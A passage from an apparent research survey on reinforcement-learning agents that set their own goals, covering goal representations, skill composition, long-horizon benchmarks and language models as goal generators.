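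IMAGINE therefore fits Boden's combinational type at most, and only for a short time. With the partner's vocabulary fixed, the rule can produce only 136 sentences, and the agent generates most of them early in training. A larger vocabulary would postpone this limit, and a grammar that allowed sentences of any length could remove it, but neither would let the agent change the space of goals itself. In a comment on Boden's essay, Alan Bundy argued that when a program appears to transform its own rules, a programmer has usually built the larger space of rules that it searches. IMAGINE does not search for new rules. It can combine the verbs "go", "grasp" and "grow" with new objects, but it cannot set itself the goal of putting a cup down gently, because it has no word for "gently" and no way to invent one.

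## What kinds of goal do people set that these agents cannot represent?

Some goals that people set themselves cannot be expressed as a single target state, so a larger vocabulary would not be enough for an agent to pursue them. Gareth Wild, for example, decided to park in every space of one supermarket's car park. The position of his car at any moment doesn't show which spaces he has already used. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, contrast his goal with a typical robotics goal, putting a red cube on a blue one.

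The formal definition of a goal allows for goals like Wild's, but they need a goal-achievement function that does more than measure the distance to a target:

| Kind of goal | Example | Possible goal-achievement function |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between objects | Put the puck anywhere beside the drawer | 1 if the puck is within 5 cm of the drawer, otherwise 0 |
| Event over time | Jump twice | 1 if the robot is on the ground and has jumped exactly twice, otherwise 0 |
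| Optimisation under a constraint | Walk as fast as possible on limited power | Speed if power use is below the limit, otherwise 0 |
| Knowledge | Find out whether the drawer is locked | Reduction in the agent's uncertainty about the answer |
| Shared achievement | Lift a box that is too heavy for one robot | 1 if two robots are holding the box off the floor, otherwise 0 |

The survey by Colas and colleagues covers many agents with relational goals, but lists goals about events over time, constrained optimisation and knowledge among the open challenges.

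### Scoring what has already happened

Suppose a robot jumps once in one episode and twice in another, and ends both in the same place and posture, with no remaining movement. The final state s is identical, so a function R_g(s) must return the same score for both episodes, although only the second achieves the goal "jump twice".

Adding up rewards over the episode doesn't capture a goal such as jumping exactly twice. If the robot earns 1 for every moment in the air, one high jump can earn as much as two low ones. A reward of 1 for each take-off would count the jumps correctly, but the robot would earn more by jumping three times. A policy that receives only the current state and the goal also cannot distinguish a robot on the ground that has jumped once, and should jump again, from one that has jumped twice and should stop.

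One repair is to add a counter c to the state, which increases at each take-off. The reward is then 1 if c = 2 and the robot is on the ground. IMAGINE's state similarly includes each object's change in size since the start of the episode. Alternatively, the reward function can have memory. For example, it can be a recurrent neural network, which updates an internal summary at every step. Colas and colleagues note that researchers had often used recurrent networks for policies but had hardly investigated them for rewards.

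A counter is reliable, but someone has to know in advance that jumps are worth counting. A network can learn what to remember if it has examples of success and failure. Both make hindsight relabelling harder, because a stored transition (s, a, s′) is no longer enough to calculate the reward for a new goal. The agent must also store the counter or reread the whole episode. The amount to remember can also be large. For a car park with n spaces, Wild needs a checklist with 2ⁿ possible combinations of used and unused spaces.

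### Constraints and knowledge

An agent can never finish a goal such as walking as fast as possible. Colas and colleagues suggest that an agent could also set itself a series of constraints on such a goal, such as using only half of its motors. They describe one partial attempt, in which an agent looked for ways to limit the health and economic costs of a simulated epidemic. The agent could choose goals that capped these costs, but it had to learn an additional value function for each constraint.

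An agent can achieve a knowledge goal without changing the world. If the arm tugs on the drawer and it doesn't move, the agent has learned something, but the table is in the same state as before. The agent's score therefore has to depend on its own beliefs. If H is its uncertainty about whether the drawer is locked, a simple score is H before the attempt minus H afterwards. But an agent could earn this score by becoming certain of the wrong answer. In embodied question answering, where an agent explores a building to answer a question, the experimenter can check the answer. An agent that sets its own questions needs another check, such as testing a prediction that follows from its answer.

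Colas and colleagues regard practice guided by learning progress as a limited form of knowledge goal, because the agent in effect aims to learn about one region of its goal space. They imagine more deliberate versions, such as learning about knitting to make a friend a pullover.

### Goals that need a partner

An agent may never achieve a shared goal if its partner is pursuing something else, even though success can be easy to recognise. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem with two simulated agents in a room with six landmarks. Six goals were to reach a single landmark, and the other 15 were cooperative goals that required the agents to jointly reach two landmarks. If each agent draws one of the 21 goals at random, they draw the same cooperative goal in only 15/21², or about 3%, of episodes.

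In tests where both agents were given the same goal, agents that had chosen their training goals independently earned an average reward of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for agents that had always received a common goal from a central program. Telling independent agents their partner's goal did not help much, which suggests that they mainly lacked episodes in which both could succeed.

Nisioti and colleagues then let the agents communicate. Before each episode, a randomly chosen leader picks a goal and sends one of 30 messages, which initially mean nothing. The follower receives the message and then chooses its own goal. Each agent keeps a table of the average reward it has received for each pairing of goal and message, and increasingly favours the pairings that have led to high rewards. Agents trained this way scored 0.91, although they learned more slowly at first.

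The agents did not always agree on a goal. Cooperative goals gave a higher reward, so when the leader signalled that it was heading for one landmark, the follower sometimes chose a cooperative goal that included that landmark. The follower then received the higher reward if the leader got there. Agents that shared goals also tended to specialise, each usually going to the same one of the two landmarks in a cooperative goal. The messages helped the agents choose among 21 fixed goals but could not add new ones.

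### Predicates

A predicate is a statement about objects that is either true or false. DECSTR, the block-arranging agent, uses two predicates, "close" and "above". With three blocks, three pairs can be close, and there are six ways for one block to be above another. A goal is therefore a list of nine true-or-false values, and the agent rewards itself when the blocks match all nine. It learned to produce all 35 physically possible configurations, including stacks and pyramids.

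These goals are more abstract than block positions, but DECSTR chooses only configurations it has already experienced. A simulated partner also helped it reach them. After an initial period of exploration, the partner began 30% of episodes with some blocks already stacked, and half of them with a block in the robot's gripper.

*Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation* compares DECSTR with a version that converts each configuration into exact target coordinates. The coordinate version learned faster, reaching a 95% success rate after 708,000 episodes, while DECSTR needed 1,238,000. Coordinates allow more informative relabelling, because almost any final position is useful as a substitute goal. But DECSTR was more efficient once trained. It could choose the easiest arrangement that matched the configuration, so its blocks travelled 26 cm less on average and it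 finished 13 steps sooner.

Another version received sentences directly as goals and had perfect rewards. It carried out 76% of single instructions but never learned to stack blocks. DECSTR first converts a sentence into a matching configuration and can try a different one if it fails. It succeeded 89% of the time on its first attempt and 99% within five. However, every test sentence described a change in one of DECSTR's nine relations, so the test suited its representation well.

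Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, combined predicates on a much larger scale in XLand, a family of simulated 3D worlds. A goal consists of one or more options, each of which is a set of predicates that must all be true. For example, a player might have to hold a purple sphere near a yellow one, or else be near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it. If φ_ij(s) is 1 when predicate j of option i is true in state s, and 0 otherwise, the reward is

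r_g(s) = max_i min_j φ_ij(s).

The minimum is 1 only if every predicate in an option is true, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option is satisfied. With about 200 predicates and up to three options of three predicates each, this format allows on the order of 10¹⁸ goals. It can express hide and seek by rewarding one player for seeing their opponent and the opponent for staying unseen. The trained agent earned some reward in every test task that people could solve, including kinds of game it had never practised.

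XLand's agent received its goals as input rather than choosing them, and a separate process decided which tasks to train on. The reward depends only on the current state, so no goal in XLand can require a player to pick up a sphere twice.

### Sentences and programs

Language can describe every kind of goal in the table, and people can easily supply new sentences. But a sentence does not come with a way to measure success. An agent such as IMAGINE has to learn one from examples, while a predicate includes its own test. Programs offer a compromise because they have recombinable parts, as sentences do, and running a program produces the score.

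Davidson and colleagues designed a small programming language for games. A program must describe how to play and score, and can also specify the room's setup and when the game ends. In one participant's game, the player throws a ball against a wall and gets a point for catching or touching it afterwards. To keep score, an interpreter converts the program into a state machine, a series of stages with rules for moving between them. The machine moves to a new stage when the player throws the ball and again when the ball touches the wall, then adds a point when the player catches or touches it. The current stage serves the same purpose as the jump counter, but the interpreter derives the stages from the program, so nobody has to design a new counter for each goal.

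Davidson and Gureckis (2024), in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the traditional view that every goal amounts to maximising future reward as inadequate, both for people who specify goals for machines and for agents that set their own. Reward-producing programs address part of this criticism. They still output a number, but they preserve the structure that determines it, so one part of a goal can be modified without changing the rest.

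### The games people invent

Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz argue in *Exploratory play, rational action, and efficient search* (2020) and *Not Playing by the Rules* (2023) that children at play deliberately set up problems in which they go to needless trouble for arbitrary rewards. A child might hop to a toy on one leg when walking would be easier. In one of their experiments, four- and five-year-olds who saw someone act inefficiently inferred that the person was playing. Chu and Schulz are challenging some theories that treat children's play as an efficient way to gather information.

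*In praise of folly* (Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2024) suggests that even a foolish or unachievable goal can be useful, because it gives people a structure for forming hypotheses and plans that can be valuable for other purposes. If so, an agent that discards every goal on which it makes no progress might miss this benefit. But the benefit comes from thinking about the goal, so an agent that responds to an impossible goal only by trying actions may not gain it anyway.

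To study the goals people set, Davidson and colleagues asked participants to invent a single-player game with a scoring system in a virtual children's bedroom full of toys. They contacted 192 people, of whom 114 finished. After removing duplicates and games that were unclear or broke the rules, they kept 98 games and translated them into programs by hand.

The games shared many parts. Five program structures accounted for almost half of all uses, but half of the 126 distinct structures appeared only once. People also relied on everyday knowledge of physics, proposing games that involved throwing balls and stacking blocks but never stacking balls.

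The researchers then built a model to generate new games. It describes each program g by 89 features, φ(g), and calculates a fitness score

f(g) = θ · φ(g),

where θ is a list of learned weights. The researchers trained the weights to give human games higher scores than versions with randomly altered parts. The model then makes random changes to programs, and sorts the results into cells according to features such as the type of gameplay. A new program enters a cell if the cell is empty or if the program's fitness is higher than that of the current occupant. This procedure encourages variety because programs compete only with others of a similar type.

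The researchers called a generated game "matched" if a human game belonged in the same cell and "unmatched" if none did. They asked 100 people to rate human, matched and unmatched games on five-point scales without knowing which were which. The table shows how much higher the human games scored on average, with an asterisk for statistically significant differences:

| Quality | Compared with matched games | Compared with unmatched games |
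|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 0.00 | 1.04* |
| Fun to play | 0.14 | 1.02* |
| Fun to watch | 0.14 | 0.89* |
| Creative | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Human-like | 0.20 | 1.40* |

Davidson and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they describe the matched games as indistinguishable from human ones, because the ratings were imprecise and the raters did not agree very well. The results are compatible with a real gap in human-likeness of up to about 0.7 points. The matched games were not just copies of the human ones. For example, in the program that shared a cell with the game of throwing a ball at a wall, the player had 30 seconds to land balls on the top shelf.

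The unmatched games are a better test of whether the model can invent new kinds of goal, and they did much worse. Their parts usually made sense but did not always fit together. In one game, the player had to throw golf balls into a bin and stack blocks, but lost four points for every golf ball that landed in the bin. Games with higher fitness tended to seem more fun and human-like but less creative, probably because the fitness score favours typical games.

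Davidson and colleagues' model cannot play the games it generates, and the researchers did not train an agent on them. They also designed the programming language around games that people had described, so the model could recombine the language's elements but not add new ones. It is also unclear how to write a program for a goal such as doing well in school. The researchers suggest that a set of possible programs might represent such a goal better than a single program.

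A follow-up, *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025), collected 394 goals for a simpler game in which each attempt launches one ball. The player chooses among 100 levels of power and 360 angles, so the researchers could calculate the score of all 36,000 possible shots for any goal. They used these scores to identify which goal a player was demonstrating, from up to eight candidates, and did so more often than chance. Programs can thus help an observer recognise a goal as well as score it, at least when the observer has a list of candidates. The participants' goals had to be achievable and objectively measurable, so this experiment also excluded the vaguer goals that people set in everyday life.

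### The cost of a wider goal space

A richer goal representation can express a larger number of both useful and useless goals. Of the 512 possible lists of values for DECSTR's predicates, 477 describe arrangements that the agent cannot produce, such as two blocks that are each above the other. In XLand, the goal of either seeing or not seeing a purple sphere is always satisfied, so an agent learns nothing by pursuing it. Davidson and colleagues show examples of failed programs, including one in which the player must put a desk in a chair.

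Each system avoids such goals differently. DECSTR considers only configurations it has already experienced, so it cannot propose new ones. As Colas and colleagues describe, XLand's training process favours tasks on which the agent rarely scores highly but usually beats a second, weaker policy. Checking this requires trial runs on each task. The game generator relies on its fitness score, which can reject incoherent programs without running them but also penalises some unusual games.

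A sensible goal can still have a faulty test. Davidson and colleagues left a few rare predicates out of their interpreter and made it more likely to miss a success than to count a failure as one. Missing a success would be the safer mistake for a learning agent, since false rewards did more harm than missing ones in the robot-arm experiments by Lin and colleagues. Partial credit can cause other problems. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) turns instructions such as potting a billiard ball "without touching a cushion" into programs, and gives credit according to the share of conditions that are true. A shot that moves nothing therefore gets half the credit if the program has one condition for potting the ball and another for avoiding the cushion.

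In the ball-launching game, checking every shot shows whether a goal is possible. An agent in a richer world cannot try every sequence of actions, and a goal it invents may require a combination of skills it has not yet tried.

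## How far can an agent combine the skills it has to reach new goals?

An agent can invent a goal instantly but may take very long to learn to reach it. DECSTR needed more than a million episodes to master 35 arrangements of three blocks, or roughly 35,000 for each. An agent that learned every goal from scratch would gain little from inventing more, because its list of goals would grow much faster than its list of skills. It might also never start learning. In the Minecraft experiment by Forestier and colleagues, agents that pursued only the cart never moved it, so they had no success to learn from. A new goal is therefore useful mainly when the agent's existing skills take it part of the way.

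How far an agent can combine its skills depends on what is new about the task. Suppose a robot arm can slide a puck to many places and can open a drawer. It may have to move the puck to a familiar target from a new starting point, or to a new target between two it has practised. In both cases, its neural network has been trained on similar examples. Putting the puck inside the drawer is harder because it combines familiar skills in a way the arm has never practised. Correct behaviour on such new combinations is called systematic generalisation. Designers can hope that it emerges from training, or they can build in a rule for composing skills.

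### One skill after another

To put the puck away, the arm can open the drawer, pick up the puck and drop it in. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh formalised such combinations in 1999 with options. An option is a policy with rules for where it can start and when it stops, and a higher-level policy treats it as a single action. If the arm chose among ten movements at each of 100 steps, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. If it instead chose among ten options three times, there would be 1,000. Voyager's library of programs reduces the search in a similar way, since one program can call another.

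A goal-conditioned agent can use any state as a subgoal, so it doesn't need a fixed list of options. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual two-level design. A high-level policy π_h(u | s, g) takes the current state s and the final goal g and outputs a subgoal u. A low-level policy π_l(a | s, u) outputs the actions that lead to u. Each policy has an easier task than a single policy would. The right first action towards a distant goal can depend on the layout of the whole environment, but the low-level policy only has to handle nearby targets.

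The agent can also estimate the value of a chain from the values of its links. In a deterministic world, let V*(s, g) = γ^d, where d is the smallest number of steps from s to g. A route through u can't be shorter than the shortest route, so

V*(s, g) ≥ V*(s, u) · V*(u, g).

If opening the drawer takes 40 steps and moving the puck into it takes another 60, the two values with γ = 0.99 are about 0.67 and 0.55. Their product, 0.37, is a lower limit on the value of the whole task, and the agent can calculate it before ever doing both in a row.

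The calculation assumes that each skill works from the state in which the previous one ended. Suppose the arm has always practised picking up the puck with its gripper free, but opening the drawer leaves the gripper hooked on the handle. The arm must then pick up the puck from an unfamiliar state, and may fail. Chaining skills therefore depends on how well the agent generalises to new states. One skill can also undo the result of another, for example if the arm knocks the drawer shut while reaching for the puck.

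### Blue or square, but not both

Some goals place several conditions on a single outcome. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) showed in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* how an agent can achieve many of these without further training. In their video game, an agent moves around a 2D world and picks up one of six objects, which are squares or circles in blue, beige or purple. After learning to collect anything blue and to collect any square, it can collect an object that is blue or square but not both, without having practised this.

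An ordinary value function would not be enough, because it reflects only the nearest suitable object. An agent next to a blue circle would have no information about a blue square farther away. Nangue Tasse and colleagues instead train an extended value function Q̄(s, g, a), which is the return from taking action a in state s when heading for a particular object g. Picking up any other object brings a large penalty, so the agent learns how to reach every object, including those that the current task doesn't reward. It can then combine two tasks as follows:

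- OR: max(Q̄₁, Q̄₂)
- AND: min(Q̄₁, Q̄₂)
- NOT: Q̄_all + Q̄_none − Q̄₁

Here Q̄_all is the value function for a task that rewards every object, and Q̄_none is the value function for a task that rewards none. NOT reflects each value within the range set by these two, so the highest possible value becomes the lowest and vice versa.

For example, suppose each step gives a reward of −0.1, reaching a suitable object gives 2 and reaching an unsuitable one gives −0.1. A blue square is three steps away, a purple circle four, a blue circle five and a purple square eight. The table gives the value of heading straight for each object. The last column, for the goal "blue or square, but not both", is the minimum of the two columns before it.

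| Object | Blue | Square | Blue OR square | NOT (blue AND square) | Blue or square, not both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Purple circle | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| Blue circle | 1.5 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Purple square | −0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The agent passes over the nearby blue square and heads for the blue circle.

This result is exact if the agent has learned its value functions perfectly and the tasks share states, actions and deterministic dynamics, differing only in the rewards for final states. For the tasks to form a true Boolean algebra, each final state must also have one of just two rewards, although the formulas for combining values hold without this condition. The episode ends when the agent picks up an object, so AND can only mean one object with both properties, not collecting something blue and then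 a square.

In a grid world with four rooms, the agent learned two base tasks, reaching either of the top rooms and reaching either of the left rooms, and could combine them to solve 16 tasks. In general, an agent that learns K base tasks can combine them to solve up to 2^(2^K) tasks. In a version with 40 goals, Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that the agent needed seven base tasks (their formula, ⌊log₂ 40⌋ + 1, gives six), while an earlier method that could only combine tasks with OR needed 40.

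The 16 tasks differ only in which rooms count as goals. Four rooms have 16 subsets, and each task is to reach any room in one of them. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, prove that every composed task reduces to a choice of this kind. However many goals there are, the agent needs only Q̄_all and Q̄_none. For any task, it takes the values of the wanted goals from Q̄_all and the rest from Q̄_none. In their experiments, learning more base tasks did not improve final performance. Composition in this algebra therefore gives an agent new ways to choose among goals it can already reach, but no combination of AND, OR and NOT will let an arm put the puck in the drawer if it has never learned to do so.

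Even this can fail when actions have random outcomes. Suppose one shot puts the puck in the left pocket 60% of the time and otherwise misses. A second does the same for the right pocket. A third always goes in, but is equally likely to land in either pocket. If the goal is "left or right", the third shot is best. But an agent that takes the maximum of the values for the separate pockets chooses one of the others, because each has a value of 0.6 for one pocket, while the third has only 0.5 for either. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that in some random environments, every non-empty set of goals has a different best action, which means 65,535 best actions for 16 goals.

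Random dynamics may do little harm to composed policies in practice. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that these policies were optimal or very close to it in additional tests with random dynamics. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof made the agent slip in a random direction with a probability of up to 0.5. In a world with 16 goals, composed policies stayed close to optimal when slips were rare but fell further below optimal as slips became more common.

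Skill Machines, a later extension by Nangue Tasse and others, lets an agent combine skills in sequence. It uses a finite state machine, similar to the one used for scoring in the games of Davidson and colleagues, and each stage runs one Boolean combination of skills. For example, an agent in a simulated office can deliver coffee before collecting the mail while avoiding the decorations. Someone still has to write the task specification in a formal language, but in principle a goal generator could do this.

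### Old skills under new rewards

Many goals involve trade-offs instead of yes-or-no conditions. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each step by a list of features φ and write its reward as

r = φ · w,

where the weights w determine how much each feature counts. Suppose the arm's features count the pucks it drops in the drawer and the times it knocks against the front. The weights (1, −1) then reward deliveries and penalise knocks.

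For each learned policy π_i, the agent learns successor features ψ_i(s, a), which are the discounted totals of each feature that it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows π_i. The value of that policy under any weights w is ψ_i(s, a) · w. For instance, a fast policy might produce eight deliveries and six knocks, and a careful policy five deliveries and one knock. If only deliveries count, the policies score 8 and 5. With weights of (1, −1), they score 2 and 4, so the careful policy is better. The agent can calculate this without trying either policy again.

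Generalised policy improvement repeats the comparison in every state:

π(s) = argmax_a max_i ψ_i(s, a) · w.

The arm might take an action from the fast policy in the middle of the table and one from the careful policy near the drawer. Barreto and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as every old policy from any starting state, and it can be better than all of them. If the estimated values are wrong by up to ε, the new policy falls short of the best old one by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) notes that this guarantee doesn't depend on successor features, which only reduce the computation needed to evaluate the old policies on a new reward. In Barreto and colleagues' experiments, the method significantly outperformed alternatives on a series of navigation tasks and on a simulated arm with two joints.

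The guarantee is only that the new policy will be at least as good as the old ones. If none of the old policies ever gets a puck into the drawer, the new one may not either.

The method also assumes that a weighted sum of the features can express the new reward. If no feature measures sound, no weights can reward the arm for working quietly. The agent can still multiply its successor features by the closest available weights, but the resulting values will be accurate for a different goal from the one intended. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some guarantees are still possible for rewards that no weighted sum of the features can express.

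Such a guarantee weakens as the closest available reward becomes a worse match for the new goal. If that reward is wrong by at most δ per step, the new policy may fall short of the best old one by up to 2δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can collect a total discounted reward above 100. An error of 0.01 per step allows a shortfall of at most 2, but an error of 0.5 allows a shortfall of 100, which leaves no guarantee. A new kind of goal, such as quietness for an agent that has only measured positions, is likely to produce errors closer to the larger one.

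*The Option Keyboard* (2021) applies these ideas to skills that last for many steps. It compares learned skills to piano keys and their combinations to chords. The agent combines the reward signals that define the skills rather than the movements themselves, because mixing movements can defeat the purpose of both skills. For example, if one skill passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, averaging their movements leads straight into it. The method worked on a resource-management problem and a simulated four-legged robot. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) points out that researchers had designed the basic skills for such experiments by hand. Its method derives these skills from statistics of the agent's own behaviour, so the agent discovers the basic skills as well as combining them.

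### How well agents reach distant goals

The theory above mostly assumes accurate value functions, which are hard to learn for goals that take many steps. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) provides simulated tasks that test whether agents can reach such goals, among other abilities. The agents learn from fixed recordings, without exploring, and then try to reach test goals, each of which is a complete state.

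In one group of tasks, a four-legged robot has to cross a maze. Some recordings contain long journeys, while others cover at most four grid cells, so the agent must join up to eight of them. The best of six methods in this comparison was HIQL, which has a two-level policy like the one described above. These were its success rates:

| Maze | Trained on long journeys | Trained on short pieces |
|---|---|---|
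| Medium | 96% | 94% |
| Large | 91% | 67% |
| Giant | 65% | 2% |

Joining pieces worked well over short distances but almost never worked in the largest maze. Performance fell just as steeply when a robot arm had to arrange more cubes. In the recordings, the arm moved one randomly chosen cube after another, so each part of the task was familiar. The best methods succeeded 68% of the time with one cube, 40% with two, 4% with three and never with four.

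Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data would solve the problem. They generated up to a billion steps of experience for each of four very hard tasks, about 1,000 times the usual amount. They also simplified the tasks, for instance by removing test goals that might require knowledge missing from the data. Even so, none of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the eight-cube task. Enlarging one method's networks to 591 million parameters, which took eight days to train, improved its results on some tasks, but it still did not master them.

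They blame the length of the tasks. Many methods in this field, including two of the four, estimate the value of a state from their own estimate for the next state, so errors accumulate with each step. In a simplified test, an agent had to learn the correct action for each of up to 4,096 states in a row, and any mistake sent it back to the start. An agent that based its estimates on states 64 steps ahead had much smaller errors than one that looked a single step ahead. Only SHARSA had some success on all four robot tasks, and no method mastered them all. SHARSA also bases its estimates on states further ahead, and it uses a separate policy to choose subgoals.

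By September 2026, *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) had improved the results with a method called DCRL. It repeatedly splits a recorded journey in half until only single steps remain. It learns the values of the shortest pieces first, then multiplies them to estimate the values of longer ones. A journey of 1,024 steps therefore needs ten rounds of multiplication instead of a chain of about 1,000 estimates. A separate part of the training finds shortcuts by connecting different journeys. DCRL uses a single policy with no subgoals.

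| Task | SHARSA | DCRL |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot in giant maze | 42% | 93% |
| Puzzle with 20 buttons | 90% | 100% |
| Puzzle with 24 buttons | 55% | 87% |
| Four cubes | 74% | 37% |
| Eight cubes | 15% | 5% |
| Average | 55% | 64% |

When Jeon and Lee trained on the longest pieces first, success in the giant maze fell from 93% to 18%. In another benchmark, CALVIN, a robot had to complete four different manipulation tasks in a row. DCRL completed all four in 8% of attempts, compared with 3% for the best hierarchical method and none for the other single-policy methods. Like the simplest form of the Boolean algebra, DCRL assumes deterministic dynamics.

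### Can larger networks replace built-in structure?

Each of these methods has some structure that its designers chose, such as subgoals or a rule for splitting journeys. In other areas of machine learning, larger networks have often made such choices unnecessary. The best evidence that this could happen here comes from *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025). Its agents explored without demonstrations and learned to recognise which future states tended to follow from an action. Their networks had up to 1,024 layers, whereas networks for this kind of problem usually have two to five.

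Agents with networks of up to 64 layers spent two to five times as long at the goal as agents with four-layer networks in robot-arm tasks, over 20 times as long in some large mazes and over 50 times as long in some tasks with a humanoid body. The largest ratios partly reflect how badly the shallow networks did, but the deeper networks also produced different behaviour. The humanoid fell or threw itself towards the target with four layers, walked with 16, and learned to vault over a wall in a maze with 256. Depth mattered more than the number of parameters. Eight narrow layers did better than four very wide ones in all three environments where both were tested.

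One experiment tested directly whether an agent could combine skills in new ways. A four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze trained only on goals at most three units from its starting point, then was tested on goals up to six units away. A four-layer network reached only the nearest test goal, four units away. A 16-layer network had moderate success, and a 64-layer network sometimes reached the farthest goal without being given subgoals or a rule for joining short journeys.

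The same work also contains evidence against relying on scale. Extra layers didn't help the methods that learn values from their own later estimates, and sometimes made them worse. They also helped little on OGBench, where the agent can't collect its own data. In an experiment outside OGBench, the researchers tested why depth helps agents that do explore by training a deep and a shallow network on identical experience. The deep one learned much more than the shallow one when a deep network had collected the experience, but both did poorly on experience from a shallow network, which had explored less. A deeper network can thus combine more of what it has seen, but it can't make up for missing experience.

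Structure still helps where scale has failed. Adding a subgoal policy took methods from no success to some success on the eight-cube task, including one that only imitates recorded behaviour. In IMAGINE, too, only the policy that treated each object separately benefited from imagined goals. But DCRL, which has no subgoal policy, outperformed hierarchical methods in mazes and puzzles, so the structure that helps need not be a hierarchy of skills.

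The results suggest that scale can replace explicit subgoals in some navigation tasks if the agent explores widely and uses a suitable learning algorithm. They don't yet support the same conclusion for rearranging objects. The cube tasks require fewer steps than the humanoid's maze, so length alone can't explain why they are so hard, and Jeon and Lee leave open why hierarchy still helps there. This difficulty matters for agents that set their own goals because each extra object multiplies the arrangements an agent could propose, and the best success rate so far with eight cubes is 15%.

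## Can language models supply goals that are both new and worth learning?

Eight cubes can form far more arrangements than an agent could practise, and few of them would be useful. A pretrained language model can help an agent choose because it has learned from text in which people describe what they do, from opening drawers to building bridges. It can also propose goals that the agent has never reached or been told about. IMAGINE could not generate the goal of putting a cup down gently because "gently" was not in its vocabulary, but a modern language model can.

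In 2023 and 2024, researchers used language models to suggest goals, describe what an agent had achieved, pick out interesting tasks, judge success, and write code for rewards and simulated worlds. The models they used, such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, are long out of date, but newer systems build on the same designs.

### Suggesting goals that suit the scene

Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, introduced a system called ELLM. At each step, a program describes the agent's surroundings in words, and a language model suggests several goals. After the agent acts, another program writes a caption c of what happened. A second language model turns the caption and each goal g into lists of numbers and compares them. Their similarity, Δ, is close to 1 when the two texts mean nearly the same thing. The reward is

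r = Δ(c, g) if Δ(c, g) > T, and 0 otherwise,

where T is a threshold. The agent receives the reward for whichever goal matches best. ELLM ignores goals that the agent has already achieved in the same episode, so the agent can't keep earning rewards for one easy action.

Du and colleagues tested ELLM in Crafter, a 2D game modelled on Minecraft. They added many useless actions, such as eating a zombie, so that common sense would help. About 65% of the language model's suggestions were sensible, suited to the situation and achievable, while 14% did not suit the situation, 16% made little sense, and 5% were impossible in the game, such as building a house. Without rewards from the game, ELLM agents learned to unlock about six of its achievements per episode. Agents rewarded for novelty unlocked fewer than three, while agents rewarded for exactly the right goals unlocked nine.

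The suggestions also limited what the agents could learn. They never included making a wood pickaxe, a key step in the game, so ELLM never rewarded the agents for making one. The agents did about as well during this training when their policies did not receive the suggested goals as input. Those agents had no goals in the sense of targets they could represent, and the language model only shaped their rewards.

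In a second test, a simulated robot had to tidy a room, and the language model judged whether each object belonged in each place. The model correctly rejected 88–94% of the wrong places but recognised only 50–88% of the right ones, depending on the room. ELLM outperformed the novelty methods in three of four rooms and did best in the two where the model's answers were most accurate. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) reports a similar pattern. Its agents, which also received suggested goals in Crafter, performed more reliably when the goals came from GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5.

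In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 does almost all the work of playing Minecraft. Its prompt sets the goal of discovering as many diverse things as possible, and lists the character's surroundings, its possessions and the tasks it has completed or failed. GPT-4 proposes a task and writes a program to carry it out. A second copy of GPT-4 judges the result and suggests corrections. Voyager adds successful programs to its library of skills. If a program still fails after four rounds of corrections, GPT-4 proposes a different task.

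Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents in the comparison. When Wang and colleagues assigned its tasks at random, it found 93% fewer items, because some tasks are too hard if attempted out of order. It also did worse with a hand-designed sequence of tasks than with the sequence GPT-4 chose. The skill library improved speed more than success. In a new world, Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts at four unfamiliar tasks with the library and in 11 of 12 without it. The library reduced the number of rounds it needed by between about a fifth and a half, depending on the task.

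These results show that GPT-4 can put Minecraft goals in a good order. They are weaker evidence that it can generate new ones, since people have written a great deal about Minecraft. The designers also guided it with a prompt that, as *VoyagerVision* (2025) notes in describing a successor to Voyager, focuses on collecting resources from wood up to diamond. GPT-4 sometimes got the game wrong and proposed goals such as crafting a copper sword, which did not exist in Minecraft at the time.

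### Describing what the agent has done

A language model can also find goals in behaviour that has already happened. Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT in this way in an agent called LMA3, which acts in a kitchen described entirely in text. ChatGPT has three roles:

- As a relabeller, it reads the transcript of an episode and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved.
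- As a goal generator, it combines two to four goals that the agent has already reached into a harder one.
- As a reward function, it reads the transcript and judges whether the agent achieved each goal.

The relabeller thus does the same job as IMAGINE's hand-written partner, but without a fixed grammar. Because the kitchen is identical in every episode, Colas and colleagues could keep the learning simple. The agent stores the shortest action sequence that has achieved each goal and chains these sequences to attempt harder goals.

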